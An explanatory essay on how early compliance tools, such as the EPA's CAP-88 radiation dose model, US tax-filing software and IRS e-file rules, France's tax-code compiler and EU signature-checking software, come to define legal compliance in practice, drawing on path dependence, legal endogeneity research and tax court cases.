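# When compliance software written first becomes the de facto legal standard

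## How a program can come to define what the law requires

Many laws set a duty in general words, such as "safe", "fair" or "valid", without saying how to check whether it has been met. Companies and officials still need a way to check, so a program that offers one early can end up determining what counts as compliance, even though no legislature decided that it should.

In a hypothetical case, a city orders every business that sells tickets online to make its website "accessible to people with disabilities" but gives no further detail. A programmer publishes a scanner that reports whether each image has a text description, whether text contrasts enough with its background, and whether form fields have labels. It cannot check whether the descriptions make sense or whether a blind customer can buy a ticket, but ticket sellers use it because it is free. Some months later, a city inspector with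 forty sites to review and no training in accessibility starts asking each business for the scanner's report. After that, a clean report is enough to pass, and a seller without one has to justify its website to the inspector even if the site is better.

The scanner began as a *reference implementation*, working code that someone publishes to show how a specification or rule can be carried out and that others copy or build on. If its author adds checklists and report templates, it becomes a *toolkit*, a packaged set of materials for assessing a product. The scanner runs *technical tests*, which check the product itself and return a measurement. Much compliance work instead consists of *process checks*, which establish only that a document, policy or procedure exists. For AI systems, the usual technical test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Once the inspector's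 habit spreads, the scanner becomes a *de facto standard*, meaning that no law requires it but departing from it is costly or risky.

### Four legal routes

A program has no legal force of its own. It gains weight by one of four legal routes, listed in descending order of formal authority:

1. A rule names the program. Anyone who wants to use something else needs the regulator's permission.
2. The law rewards its use, through a presumption that the user complies or through a *safe harbour*, a course of action that the law protects from liability or penalty.
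3. People need it to file or to sell. A tax office may take returns only in one electronic format, or a large buyer may turn away products that come without a certain test report.
4. Courts and inspectors accept it. The law is silent about the program, and officials treat its output as evidence all the same.

The European Union bases much of its product law on rewards of the second kind. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a technical standard, called a *harmonised standard*, to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities must treat a product that meets it as meeting the legal requirements it covers. This rule is called the *presumption of conformity*. The maker, or for some products an outside body, shows that the product complies in a procedure called *conformity assessment*. A maker may argue compliance without using the standard, though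 few would choose to. The system depends on the standards arriving in time, and those for the EU's AI Act have not.

A tool's formal authority doesn't reliably show how tightly it binds in practice. A firm can decline a safe harbour and risk having to defend itself in court, but it has to use a filing portal's format if the portal accepts no other. A small business facing an inspector may never notice that the ticket sellers' scanner has the weakest legal basis of these tools.

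### CAP-88, a program named in a rule

A US rule on radioactive air pollution is an example of the strongest route. It covers Department of Energy sites, some of which occupy hundreds of square miles. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes them as places where staff research nuclear energy and weapons or process and store radioactive waste. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the limit as a dose. Emissions must not cause any member of the public to receive more than 10 millirem in a year, roughly a thirtieth of what the average American receives from natural sources.

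An instrument at the fence can't measure that dose, because it depends on where the wind carries the material, who lives there, and what they breathe and eat. The rule, set out in *Emission monitoring and test procedures* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal code), therefore has operators measure what leaves their stacks and vents, then calculate the dose with one of two computer models, CAP-88 or AIRDOS-PC, or with another procedure that the EPA has approved beforehand. A site where the most exposed person lives within 3 kilometres of every source may use a third EPA program, COMPLY. According to a Department of Energy (2020) brief on the rule, each site must demonstrate in an annual report to the EPA that it met the 10-millirem standard. In nearly every practical sense, being under the limit means that the model calculates a dose below 10 millirem.

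The drafters did leave a way round the model. With prior approval, a site may measure the air where people are exposed instead of calculating how the material disperses. The conditions are demanding. Sampling must be continuous, and the equipment must be able to pick out, against natural background, a concentration that would give a tenth of the permitted dose. The operator then compares each radionuclide's measured concentration C with a level L printed in the regulation. Every C must be below its L, and the fractions must also satisfy

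C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … < 1

so that two substances at 60% and 50% of their levels fail together although each would pass alone.

The model also does not replace instruments at the source. Operators must fully measure emissions from any release point that could by itself cause more than 1% of the permitted dose, and they must calculate that potential dose as if there were no pollution-control equipment. Smaller release points need periodic confirmatory measurements.

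When a rule names a method, the method can stay in the law long after it has been revised. The EPA issued the rule in December 1989 and tied stack sampling to a guide that the American National Standards Institute had published in 1969. The institute substantively revised the guide in 1999. To change the federal requirement, the EPA had to issue a formal amendment, which it published in the Federal Register (2002) and which applied only to new stacks. The text in force in July 2026 still allows sampling at existing stacks to follow the 1969 guide, and it still names AIRDOS-PC, a program from the 1980s.

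An appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) provides an even simpler stand-in for federal sites outside the Energy Department. A facility counts as compliant if its average emission concentrations fall below the values in a printed table, and only a facility that fails this test must estimate a dose. The regulator chose this proxy openly and published it, but no regulator makes such a decision about most of the tools that gain legal weight by weaker routes.

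### Why the early tool stays

CAP-88 persists because legal text names it, but tools that no rule names also persist, and economists have a general account of why. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled people choosing between technologies that each improve as more people adopt them (increasing returns). In his model, early chance events can commit a whole economy to one technology. That technology may be inefficient, cannot be predicted from ordinary supply and demand, and is hard to dislodge with standard taxes or subsidies.

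Suppose tool B is worth 50 hours of work a year more to some firms than tool A, while other firms prefer A. Each existing user of a tool also saves a newcomer one hour a year, through shared templates and staff who already know it. Once A is more than 50 users ahead, even the firms that would otherwise prefer B pick A. Every newcomer then widens the gap, and B's advantage no longer affects the choice, even if A leads only because it happened to be published in March and B in June.

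The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use the same one. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David wrote about in 1985. IIASA, the research institute that issued Arthur's working paper, pairs it with the victory of VHS over Beta videotape. Economists have since disputed whether the losers in those contests really were better. The point about compliance doesn't depend on that dispute, because it relies only on the milder claim on the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page that the winner "need not be the best".

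The returns to adopting a common compliance tool come partly from officials. An inspector who has read two hundred reports in one format reads the next one quickly, but reads the first report in a new format slowly and with suspicion. Figures can be compared from year to year only if the method stays the same. The first firm to depart from common practice also takes a legal risk that the fifth does not. Arthur found that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse, and compliance officers spend much of their time guessing what others will accept. *The structure of invention* (2007), which credits both Arthur and David, describes the same process in a professional community, where one of several practices gains adherents, partly by chance, others find it advantageous to conform, and the practice locks in.

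Chance plays a part in which check comes first, but programmers also start with what a program can do. According to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tax software is the clearest success so far in automating compliance because its inputs and outputs are mostly numbers, the legal reasoning is mostly arithmetic, the facts are already in digital form, and every piece of evidence links back to a source document. Few legal duties have these features. A program can tell whether an image has a description, but a person has to judge whether the description helps anyone, so the scanner's author wrote only the first check. Because of increasing returns, the properties that were easy to test in the first year can still be the ones that count twenty years later.

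Language models are changing which legal rules are easy to turn into code. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) describes a system in which a model translates legal provisions into executable code, using a template that separates whether the provision applies, whether the conduct complies, and what legal effect follows. A checklist then ties the code to the facts of a particular case. The worked examples come from the Personal Information Protection Act, a privacy statute that takes much more than arithmetic to apply. If such systems work well, the old bias towards encoding rules about countable things should weaken. The code still fixes one reading of the statute, which a language model has now produced.

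### Whose reading of the law

"Technologies of Compliance", a 2010 *Texas Law Review* article by the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, focuses on that problem in the software that financial firms use to manage risk. According to Caroline Bradley's pre-publication review for Jotwell, Bamberger argues that programmers who build compliance systems have to decide what the law means, because someone must turn a phrase like "adequate reserves" into a number before a computer can apply it. Financial regulators had deliberately chosen broad principles over detailed rules to make firms think about their own risks, and the software turned the principles back into rules. Managers had already distorted the law a little in applying it, and the programs distorted it again in ways the managers might not fully understand.

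Bamberger's objection is as much about government as about accuracy. Public agencies write rules through a public process. In a compliance product, experts from separate fields, who communicate with each other imperfectly, make the equivalent decisions in private, and regulators never see them. He therefore proposes more transparency, regulators with better technical skills, joint work between regulators and firms, and room for human judgment.

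Every accountant and every office manual also embeds a reading of the law, but software spreads one reading to far more people. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) gives the example of TurboTax, the American tax program. Employees of its maker, Intuit, made subjective choices about what the income tax code means, and millions of users adopt those choices without knowing it, though courts have mostly held users responsible for the program's mistakes. An accountant who misreads a provision misleads a few hundred clients, and another accountant may read it correctly. When software repeats the same error for every user, the error is easier to find and a single update can correct it for everyone, an advantage that Bamberger underrates.

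### How courts come to accept the evidence

Bamberger explains how a private reading of the law gets into the tool, and Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, explained how courts come to adopt such a reading. She studied employment discrimination, where the compliance devices she examined were policies and offices, not software. Her theory describes the weakest legal route, acceptance by courts and inspectors, and she tested it on a large body of evidence.

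She used the term *legal endogeneity* for the process by which organisations help shape the meaning that judges later give to the laws regulating them. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination at work in very general terms, and neither it nor related statutes require employers to adopt any particular procedure. Employers wanted visible evidence of compliance, so they created grievance procedures, equal-opportunity offices and written discipline policies. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, an early statement of the theory from 1999, traces the sequence for grievance procedures. Professionals promote a way of complying, organisations adopt it to cut costs and signal good faith, and courts adjust their idea of fairness to include it.

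In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a 2018 review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, the Harvard sociologist Frank Dobbin recounts how personnel managers and diversity experts exaggerated the legal risk so that executives would adopt their measures. Defence lawyers then brought those measures to court. Judges at first mentioned grievance procedures occasionally and later treated them as relevant. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as a defence in two harassment cases. Dobbin writes that the measures survive because there is evidence "that they work in court".

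*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment-discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The researchers took every fiftieth case from a legal database, in date order, and law students with at least 100 hours of training coded each opinion for its treatment of 45 kinds of organisational structure. They tracked whether judges mentioned a structure, thought it relevant to discrimination, and *deferred* to it. A judge deferred by treating the structure as a sign of non-discrimination without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it did not. An opinion did not count as deferential if the judge examined the structure's adequacy even minimally.

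*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), a harassment case, shows how far courts can defer to an employer's policy. The complaint procedure in the employer's anti-harassment policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused, and offered no protection against retaliation. She testified that she and several co-workers had been too afraid to use it. The court acknowledged the defects but ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do". By contrast, the court in *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986) did not defer to the employer, which defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its rule against employing relatives. The judges examined how the company had applied the rule, found that the company had overlooked it for many men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the employee.

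Deference rose over the period. It appeared in 20 to 30% of district court opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the researchers found none before 1980 and almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Deference was most likely when the employee lacked power and when the legal theory depended on something judges cannot observe, such as the employer's intent. That last result applies to software because the properties that the scanner's author found hardest to code are also the hardest for officials to see, and officials are most likely to welcome a report of any kind on those properties.

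In a follow-up study, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same data to test whether judges' deference was associated with case outcomes. Their statistical model controlled for the type of case, the parties and the year. Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the odds that the employee won anything. The drop was only slightly larger, about 70%, when a judge had examined a structure and found it adequate.

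Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether deference led judges to rule for employers or whether judges who had already decided used the policy as a justification. The association between deference and rulings for employers holds when they compare opinions by the same judge. It also holds among 450 rulings on employers' requests to end a case without trial, where judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. These results make after-the-fact justification a less likely explanation, but do not rule it out. The share of opinions with deference rose up to 1999, when the sample ends, but employers had far more policies to point to by then than in 1970, so the share could have risen even if judges examined each policy as carefully as before.

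Dobbin lists studies that apply Edelman's theory outside the workplace, to insider trading, prison rape and restaurant hygiene. Dobbin also cites the corporate ethics codes that followed the Enron scandal, for which consultants wrote one-size-fits-all guidelines that had no real force. The theory requires a vague law, professionals with a solution to sell, and officials who cannot easily observe what the law is meant to regulate. All three conditions can hold for compliance software. The employment studies do not show whether officials then defer to the software's output, which has to be established separately for each program.

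### The case for early tools

A vague duty can also harm people when there is no tool for checking compliance. Before the scanner existed, a ticket seller could not tell whether its website complied, and an inspector could not show that it didn't, so enforcement depended on who complained loudest. The radiation limit would be nearly meaningless without an accompanying calculation. Because the Energy Department's sites use the same short list of models, an official can compare one site's annual figure with another's, or with the previous year's, and ask why it changed or differs.

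The other half of the argument is about cost. *Eiger* (2022), a proposal for executable regulation, argues that it is wasteful for every regulated firm to separately turn the same legal text into a specification its computers can run. Large banks can afford to do this, but small firms mostly cannot. The paper proposes that legislators publish laws in prose and code together, which would let them use version control, automated testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires). This would also address much of Bamberger's complaint, because a public body would again make the choices about what the law means.

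*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026), a report from the US Computing Research Association (CRA), is more cautious. It favours automating parts of compliance work but treats the written regulation as the authoritative source of legal meaning and code as a supporting artifact. This is surely the right ranking, but it only matters when someone raises a conflict between the two, and most of the time nobody does. The inspector with forty sites, for example, reads the software's report and doesn't check it against the regulation.

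### Omission and displacement

Both sides can be right about the same tool because they are often talking about different things. An *omission* is a property that the law's purpose covers but the tool does not check. Every tool has omissions, and they are easy to list. *Displacement* is an omission that matters because people stop checking the property once the tool exists.

In the ticket example, the scanner omits any check of whether a blind customer can buy a ticket. If the city used to pay blind testers to try the sites and cancelled their contract when the scanner reports began to arrive, the scanner has displaced their testing, and ticket buyers are worse off. If nobody had ever tested the sites, the city has gained three checks and lost none, and the only complaint against the scanner is that it could be better. The two cases call for different remedies, but the scanner's code is identical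 in both, so telling them apart requires evidence of what inspectors looked at before the tool arrived, where the budget went afterwards, and what happens in a neighbouring city that never adopted it.

Such evidence is scarce. There is little reason to suspect that CAP-88 displaced direct measurement, since a dose of a few millirem is so hard to distinguish from natural background that hardly anyone would have been measuring it, and the rule still requires instruments on the stacks. The employment cases come much closer to showing displacement. In *Leopold*, the court had the facts about the complaint procedure and could have examined them with almost no effort, but the judge set them aside because a policy existed. Even so, a finding of displacement strictly requires knowing what judges would have done with the same facts had no such policies existed, and the data do not show this.

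### When a tool and a rule agree

When a regulation requires exactly what an earlier program checks, there are three explanations to test before concluding that the regulation came from the program. The drafters may have looked at the software firms were already using and written its checks into the regulation. The programmer and the drafters may both have copied an older source, such as a professional guideline. Or the regulator may have written both the program and the regulation.

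Dates alone settle very little, since the tool could have come first under all three explanations. Details that nobody would arrive at independently, such as an odd threshold, a peculiar order of headings, or a mistake, are better evidence. If the tool and the rule share such a detail and the older guideline lacks it, copying from the guideline cannot fully explain the match. Consultation records and the names of the drafting committee's members also help.

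CAP-88 came before the 1989 rule that names it, as the "88" suggests, but it is a weak example of software shaping law because the EPA produced both and was adopting its own model. For stack sampling, the agency borrowed a guide that was already twenty years old.

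## Tax software and the returns it allows

The US radiation rule requires operators to calculate doses with a named program, but no law requires Americans to calculate their income tax with one. They may still fill in the forms by hand, though few do. Over the five years to about 2022, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) received more than 86% of individual returns electronically. The IRS gave that figure in *Electronic Filing Barriers Increase Taxpayer Burden*, a published exchange with its Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office that takes up taxpayers' problems. For an electronic return, a commercial program turns the taxpayer's answers into figures, and the IRS's own system then accepts the return or sends it back. Both pieces of software carry legal weight because people need them to file electronically.

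### One return, from interview to acceptance

Dana, a hypothetical unmarried nurse, supports a ten-year-old daughter. In 2025 she earned $52,000 in wages and $300 in bank interest. Her tax program takes her through an interview about her marital status, who lived in her home and for how long, and the figures on her employer's wage statement. It uses her answers to classify her as a head of household and subtracts the $23,625 standard deduction for that status, which leaves $28,675. The tax is 10% of the first $17,000 and 12% of the rest, or $3,101, and a $2,200 credit for the child reduces it to $901. Her employer withheld $3,000 during the year, so she should get $2,099 back.

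The arithmetic is easy, and tax software applies most of the law through its interview questions. If the girl spends alternate weeks with her father, it may be hard to decide whether she "lived with" Dana for more than half the year, but the program requires a number of months.

Next the program converts the return into XML, a text format that labels every piece of data. The IRS's *Modernized e-File (MeF) Guide for Software Developers and Transmitters* (2025) sets out how. A *schema* for each form lists the permitted fields, the kind of data each may hold and how many times each may repeat. Sometimes the schema allows more entries than the printed form, as with dependants, where it allows a hundred and the printed form has lines for four.

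Dana signs with a five-digit number she chooses. To confirm her identity, she enters her date of birth and either last year's number or last year's income, according to IRS staff instructions (2025). The software company must pass her return on within 24 hours.

The agency's system compares the file with the schema and then applies a long list of *business rules*. One rule requires that the total assets on the front of a company's return equal the total on its balance sheet. Another fails any return whose phone number is all zeros. Others check for missing documents, sums that don't add up, duplicate returns, or mismatches with the agency's records. If a return breaks a rule, the system sends back the rule's number and an error message, which the software company is supposed to translate into plain language.

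These technical checks catch real errors, but they cannot establish whether what Dana typed is true, or whether it means in law what she took it to mean. *Tax Court Rules Bathroom Deduction All Wet* (Erb, 2011) describes the case of Luis Bulas, a Florida accountant who had spent seven years at the IRS and who claimed a spare bedroom, a hallway and a bathroom as a home office. A program can divide the bedroom's 226.3 square feet by the home's 2,677.34 and get the 8.45% that the IRS allowed. But the law also requires that the space be used exclusively for business, and Bulas testified that his children and personal guests used the bathroom. He lost the deduction for the bathroom and the hallway.

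A paper form would not have caught this either. The system took over clerks' work, such as checking sums and signatures, and there is no sign that anyone inspected bathrooms before accepting a return. The evidence here suggests that the system failed to add a check on these facts, rather than removing an existing one.

### Lawful returns that do not fit

Some returns are correct and still cannot go through. Consider Maya, a hypothetical designer who keeps her books from July to June. Tax law lets an individual who keeps books that way adopt the same twelve months as her tax year. Her profits are:

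| Half-year | Profit |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | $20,000 |
| July–December 2025 | $30,000 |
| January–June 2026 | $70,000 |
| July–December 2026 | $40,000 |

Maya's return for the year ending in June 2026 should show $100,000. A calendar-year return would show $50,000 for 2025 or $110,000 for 2026, so neither would show the amount she must legally report. The IRS guide lists fiscal-year returns among the individual returns its system does not accept. Maya can mail a paper return or ask the IRS to approve a change to a tax year that the system accepts.

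The guide doesn't quite match the system. A general list excludes amended returns and those of estates and trusts from electronic filing, but an earlier passage explains how to file amended returns electronically for individuals, estates and trusts. Developers presumably follow the schemas.

In other cases the commercial program is the obstacle. TurboTax's *Why can't I e-file my return?* lists overrides first, meaning figures the user has typed over ones the program filled in. The Taxpayer Advocate Service asked the IRS to meet with software companies and find a way for such returns to be e-filed. The IRS declined, saying that locked fields keep users from entering wrong values and having their returns rejected. The Advocate accepted this for totals that the program computes or carries over, but replied that well-informed taxpayers should be able to override other fields after sufficient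 warning.

The same exchange covers a broader proposal that the IRS accept imperfect returns and set them aside for review. The IRS refused because many of its most frequently broken rules stop fraud and duplicate claims. The Advocate replied that rejected returns are often refiled on paper, leaving the agency no better off than if it had accepted the electronic versions. That seems right for honest filers, but it overlooks fraudulent returns that are never refiled.

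Rejections affect many honest filers. The Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that they push millions of returns onto paper, and that the most common reason for rejecting 2020 returns was failed identity verification, such as a wrong figure for the previous year's income. In a survey by the research organisation MITRE, which the IRS cites, 84 of 1,282 respondents had filed on paper, most of them after a rejection. The sample is small, but it doesn't suggest that paper filers are mainly people who dislike computers.

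The law requires professional preparers to file electronically, but they may file on paper if they cannot fix a rejected return or if their software lacks a form. Taxpayers can therefore still take lawful positions that the electronic format doesn't accept, but doing so is slower and more troublesome, and a taxpayer who is unsure of her position will often give it up.

### A rejected return can still be a return

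In *Robin J. Fowler v. Commissioner* (2020), the U.S. Tax Court ruled against the IRS on the legal effect of a rejected return. Fowler's accountant filed his 2013 return electronically on October 15, 2014. The system rejected it because it lacked an Identity Protection PIN, an extra number that the IRS typically issues to victims of identity theft. The accountant filed the same tax information again with the number on April 30, 2015, and the system accepted it.

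The IRS has three years from filing to assess more tax, and it sent Fowler its notice on April 5, 2018. That was 25 days before the deadline if the period began with the accepted return, but nearly six months too late if it began with the rejected one.

Under the established test the court applied, a document counts as a return if it purports to be one, contains enough data to calculate the tax, is an honest and reasonable attempt to comply, and is signed by the taxpayer under penalty of perjury. Only the signature was seriously in dispute. The IRS's instructions for 2013 listed two kinds of PIN as electronic signatures, and Fowler's return carried one of them. The court said the extra number did not become part of the signature "simply because respondent's software will reject an efiled return without it". It also held that filing depends on delivery rather than acceptance, because a taxpayer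 cannot accept a return. Fowler won, but the judges left open whether the IRS could make the extra number part of the signature in future.

The principle is less helpful to someone who kept no copy of the return. In *A Failed E-Filed Return Hit With Penalties*, the accountant Hamilton (2020) describes the case of John Spottiswood, who mistyped a dependant's social security number in TurboTax. The IRS rejected the return, and he didn't see the notice in his TurboTax account. Because the IRS had not accepted the return, the bank transfer for the almost $400,000 he owed never happened. The IRS charged him more than $89,000 for filing late, on top of a penalty for paying late. He argued that he had filed, but he couldn't produce the return, so the court could not apply the test to it. The court also did not accept that a reasonable person would fail to notice $400,000 still in the bank.

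### Blaming the program

Taxpayers have also tried to use the software as an excuse. When someone understates tax substantially or through negligence, the IRS can add a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, unless the taxpayer shows reasonable cause and good faith. The popular version of the excuse dates from 2009, when Timothy Geithner implied at his confirmation hearing for Treasury Secretary that TurboTax was behind his failure to pay self-employment tax. The IRS waived his penalties. Marr (2013), in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, describes a series of taxpayers who then tried the same argument in the Tax Court and lost. One of them, Parker, had worked for the same employer as Geithner and made the same mistake with the same program. The court told him to prove reasonable cause on the facts of his own case.

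The reasoning is clearest in *Lam* (2010), which TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects “Geithner Defense”* (2010) quotes at length. Ms. Lam had deducted losses on a rental property where her father lived rent-free, and had treated trading losses as ordinary business losses. The court accepted that she had made the errors in good faith, but found that a prudent person would have done more, because she had not consulted a professional or looked up the form's instructions. It also found that no flaw in TurboTax had caused the errors. Tax software, it said, is "only as good as the information one inputs into it", a line from a 2000 decision that the court has used many times since. The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer Cannot Blame Software* reports that the court repeated it when a taxpayer named Bulakites blamed TurboTax for his mistakes.

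The exception is *Olsen v. Comm'r* (November 2011), in which the U.S. Tax Court cancelled a $1,859 penalty on a $9,297 tax shortfall. Kurt Olsen, a government patent attorney, had to report interest that his wife received from her late mother's estate, on a form that neither had seen before. He bought a more sophisticated version of his tax software as a precaution. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake transcribing the rest, and the interest never appeared on the return. He ran the program's verification features, but they did not reveal the problem. The judge explained that the most important factor is the taxpayer's effort to get the tax right, and that an isolated transcription error is consistent with reasonable effort. The court decided the case under a simplified procedure, so the decision set no precedent.

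Marr thinks the court got *Olsen* wrong, partly because Olsen made the mistake himself, so a defence that blames software did not fit the facts. That description of the facts is fair, but it makes the decision look less odd. The court excused a careful man for a typing error and did not hold that a program's answer protects the person who relies on it. On that reading, *Lam* and *Olsen* apply the same rule.

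Running a tax program's own checks doesn't guarantee that a taxpayer will be excused for errors in the return. In *Bartlett v. Comm'r* (2012), a taxpayer said she had relied on TurboTax to prepare her return properly. The U.S. Tax Court said the mistakes were hers because she had entered some of the information incorrectly.

A couple named Busch had a better complaint about the software itself. They paid and entered $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, but the program dropped the decimal point and recorded $2,120,125, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen*. Their defence against the penalty also failed, as Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense* records. A deduction a hundred times too large is hard to miss on a final read-through. None of these decisions settles the harder case of a program that misreads an obscure provision in a way no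 ordinary user could spot. *The TurboTax Defense*, a law journal article, criticises the courts for not clarifying when the defence is justifiable and asks the Treasury to write guidelines.

Judges have not deferred to tax software the way Edelman found they deferred to employers' grievance procedures. One likely reason is that a tax judge can work out the right answer from the receipts, while nobody can establish an employer's motives that way. The software still governs what people file, because the interview and the business rules shape every electronic return before it is submitted. Courts see only the few returns that are disputed, and they see them years later. Fowler waited almost six years after his first attempt to file before a court ruled in his favor. Because the penalty falls on the user, these rulings put little pressure on the companies that write the questions.

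### Official answers that do not bind the agency

Users of the IRS's own online tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant, respond to a series of questions and then see an answer, for instance on whether an expense is deductible. The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied it, along with chatbots at other federal agencies, in *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020). They found that such tools present complex law as simpler than it is, which they call *simplexity*. An answer can leave out an exception or present a contested standard as a flat rule, and these deviations sometimes favour the taxpayer and sometimes the government.

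A user who gets too generous an answer from the IRS's tool cannot hold the agency to it, because the statute and regulations still determine what she owes. A user who gets too strict an answer may give up a deduction and never find out. Blank and Osofsky point out that people with paid advisers are better protected from both errors, which therefore mainly hurt the people the agency built the tool for. The argument for having the tool is that most people cannot understand the full rules, and a free, roughly correct answer may well be better than a guess.

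### France, where the state computes the tax

The interview in private tax software matters much less in France. Taxpayers declare their income and circumstances, and the public finances directorate (DGFiP) computes the tax with its own program. Bamberger's objection to private programmers deciding what public law means therefore has less force there, but for years citizens could not inspect how the government's programmers had interpreted the law either. DGFiP released the source code in 2016, after a request for access and a court order.

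Publication alone did not let outsiders reproduce the calculation. DGFiP had written the rules in M, a language it designed around 1990, and no one outside the agency had a working compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko built one, called Mlang, and described it in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2021). They had to reverse-engineer the meaning of M, including how it does arithmetic on boxes the taxpayer left blank.

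The researchers also found that part of the calculation was missing from the release. To apply some provisions, DGFiP runs the main computation several times with altered inputs, for example with and without certain tax advantages, and compares the results. The instructions for those repeated runs were in separate C code that DGFiP had not published. Anyone who compiled only the public files would have got wrong answers for some households, with no way of knowing which. The researchers obtained access, rewrote the unpublished part in a small language of their own, and checked the result against DGFiP's private test cases. DGFiP then began moving its production system to Mlang.

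Mlang reproduces what the tax office computes, which may not be what the statute requires. Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Protzenko took up that problem in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). A Catala file contains the text of the statute, and under each passage the programmer writes the few lines of code that implement it, so a lawyer can read the two together.

Catala also copies the structure of statutes, which state a general rule first and exceptions afterward, sometimes many pages later. US law, for example, lets people who sell their main home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain couples who file jointly. An ordinary programmer would merge the two into a single test and lose the link to the text. Catala code puts the $250,000 limit under the first paragraph and the $500,000 limit under the second,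 marked as an exception, so when the legislature amends one paragraph, the programmer knows which lines to change. While encoding French family benefits this way, the researchers found an error in the official implementation.

Someone using the method still has to decide how to interpret the law. A lawyer checking the code for Bulas's home office would find a yes-or-no input called something like "exclusive use" under the right provision, but the dispute would be about whether to enter yes or no.

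### Testing without an answer key

DGFiP had test cases to check Mlang against. Outsiders who want to test American tax software have no such set. To create one, they would have to pay experts to work out thousands of returns by hand, and the experts would still disagree on some of them. Software engineers call it the *oracle problem* when a tester can run a program but has no independent source of right answers.

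In *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, Saeid Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues (2023) describe a way to find errors without knowing the correct tax. *Metamorphic testing* compares two results that must stand in a known relation. For example, a tester could run Dana's return twice, changing only her age from 64 to 65. The law gives older people a larger deduction, so if the program shows her tax going up, it is wrong. A computer can generate thousands of such pairs at random.

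The researchers worked with legal and tax experts to derive relations of this kind from IRS documents on the earned income credit for low-paid workers, the credits for children and the credits for education. They ran the tests on an open-source tax program and used decision trees, which are simple branching diagrams, to show which features the failing returns had in common. The faults included unreliable results when the tax was close to zero and eligibility conditions missing from updated versions of the program. The missing conditions are more worrying, because a user could receive a credit the law denies her and then, on the reasoning in *Lam*, face a penalty for it.

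The method can miss an error that affects both results it compares. If a program gives everyone a deduction that is $1,000 too small, for example, Dana's two results shift together and the test passes. The relations are also based on someone's reading of IRS documents, which themselves simplify the law. The study covered an open-source program, so it gives no error rate for the commercial programs that most people use.

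### Direct File

For two filing seasons, the IRS offered its own interview-style tax software, a free website called Direct File. It began as a pilot in 12 states in 2024, with about 140,000 accepted returns, and grew to 25 states and nearly 300,000 returns in 2025. The agency that enforced the law now also wrote the questions, without a private intermediary, but it still had to leave things out. Direct File handled only certain kinds of income and only the standard deduction, so someone who wanted to deduct large medical bills or mortgage interest had to file another way.

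In 2025 the IRS published most of the code for Direct File. Its core component, the Fact Graph, records each fact about a taxpayer and the rule for deriving it from other facts, so a reader can trace a figure such as a tax credit back to the answers behind it. The code was the closest thing the United States had to an official reference implementation of the individual income tax, though it covered only simple cases. In November 2025 the agency told the participating states that Direct File would not be available in 2026.

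The code is still public, but it encodes the rules for 2024 income. Congress raised the standard deduction and the child credit for 2025. Applying the 2024 rules to Dana's 2025 figures would give a tax of about $1,320, roughly $420 more than she owes.

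## Electronic signatures and what a valid signature proves

A five-digit number can be enough to sign a tax return, but EU law requires more before an electronic signature has the same legal effect in every member state as a handwritten one. The signer needs a cryptographic key on an approved device, and the recipient needs software that can check the signature. The eIDAS regulation of 2014, which governs electronic identification and signatures, states the conditions in general terms. Technical standards supply the details, and the European Commission publishes a free program, the Digital Signature Service (DSS), that implements those standards.

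### How a digital signature works

Ines, a hypothetical architect in Lisbon, signs a PDF contract to design a house in Vienna for €18,000. Her software first computes a *hash* of the file, a fixed-length number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing the fee or even adding a space produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second document with the same hash.

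Ines also has a pair of linked keys. She keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. In RSA, a widely used method, both depend on the product of two prime numbers. A toy version uses 3 × 11 = 33, with 3 as the public exponent and 7 as the private one. If the hash is 4, her device computes

4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The signature is 16. Her client Jonas computes 16³ mod 33, gets 4, and compares it with the hash of the file he received. They match, so whoever signed this file had the private key. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can also work out the private exponent. Real keys therefore use random primes about three hundred digits long, because nobody has a practical way to split their product.

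Jonas still doesn't know whose key it is. For that he needs a *certificate*, a statement signed by a company called a trust service provider that links the public key to Ines's name. The provider can revoke the certificate, for example if she loses the smartcard that holds her private key. To check the provider, Jonas's software looks it up in a *trusted list*. Each member state publishes one, showing which providers have passed an audit and gained official status, and the Commission publishes a signed list of these lists. A *timestamp* is a provider's signed statement that the file existed at a certain moment. Without one, the only evidence of when Ines signed is the time from her own computer's clock, which she can set to any date.

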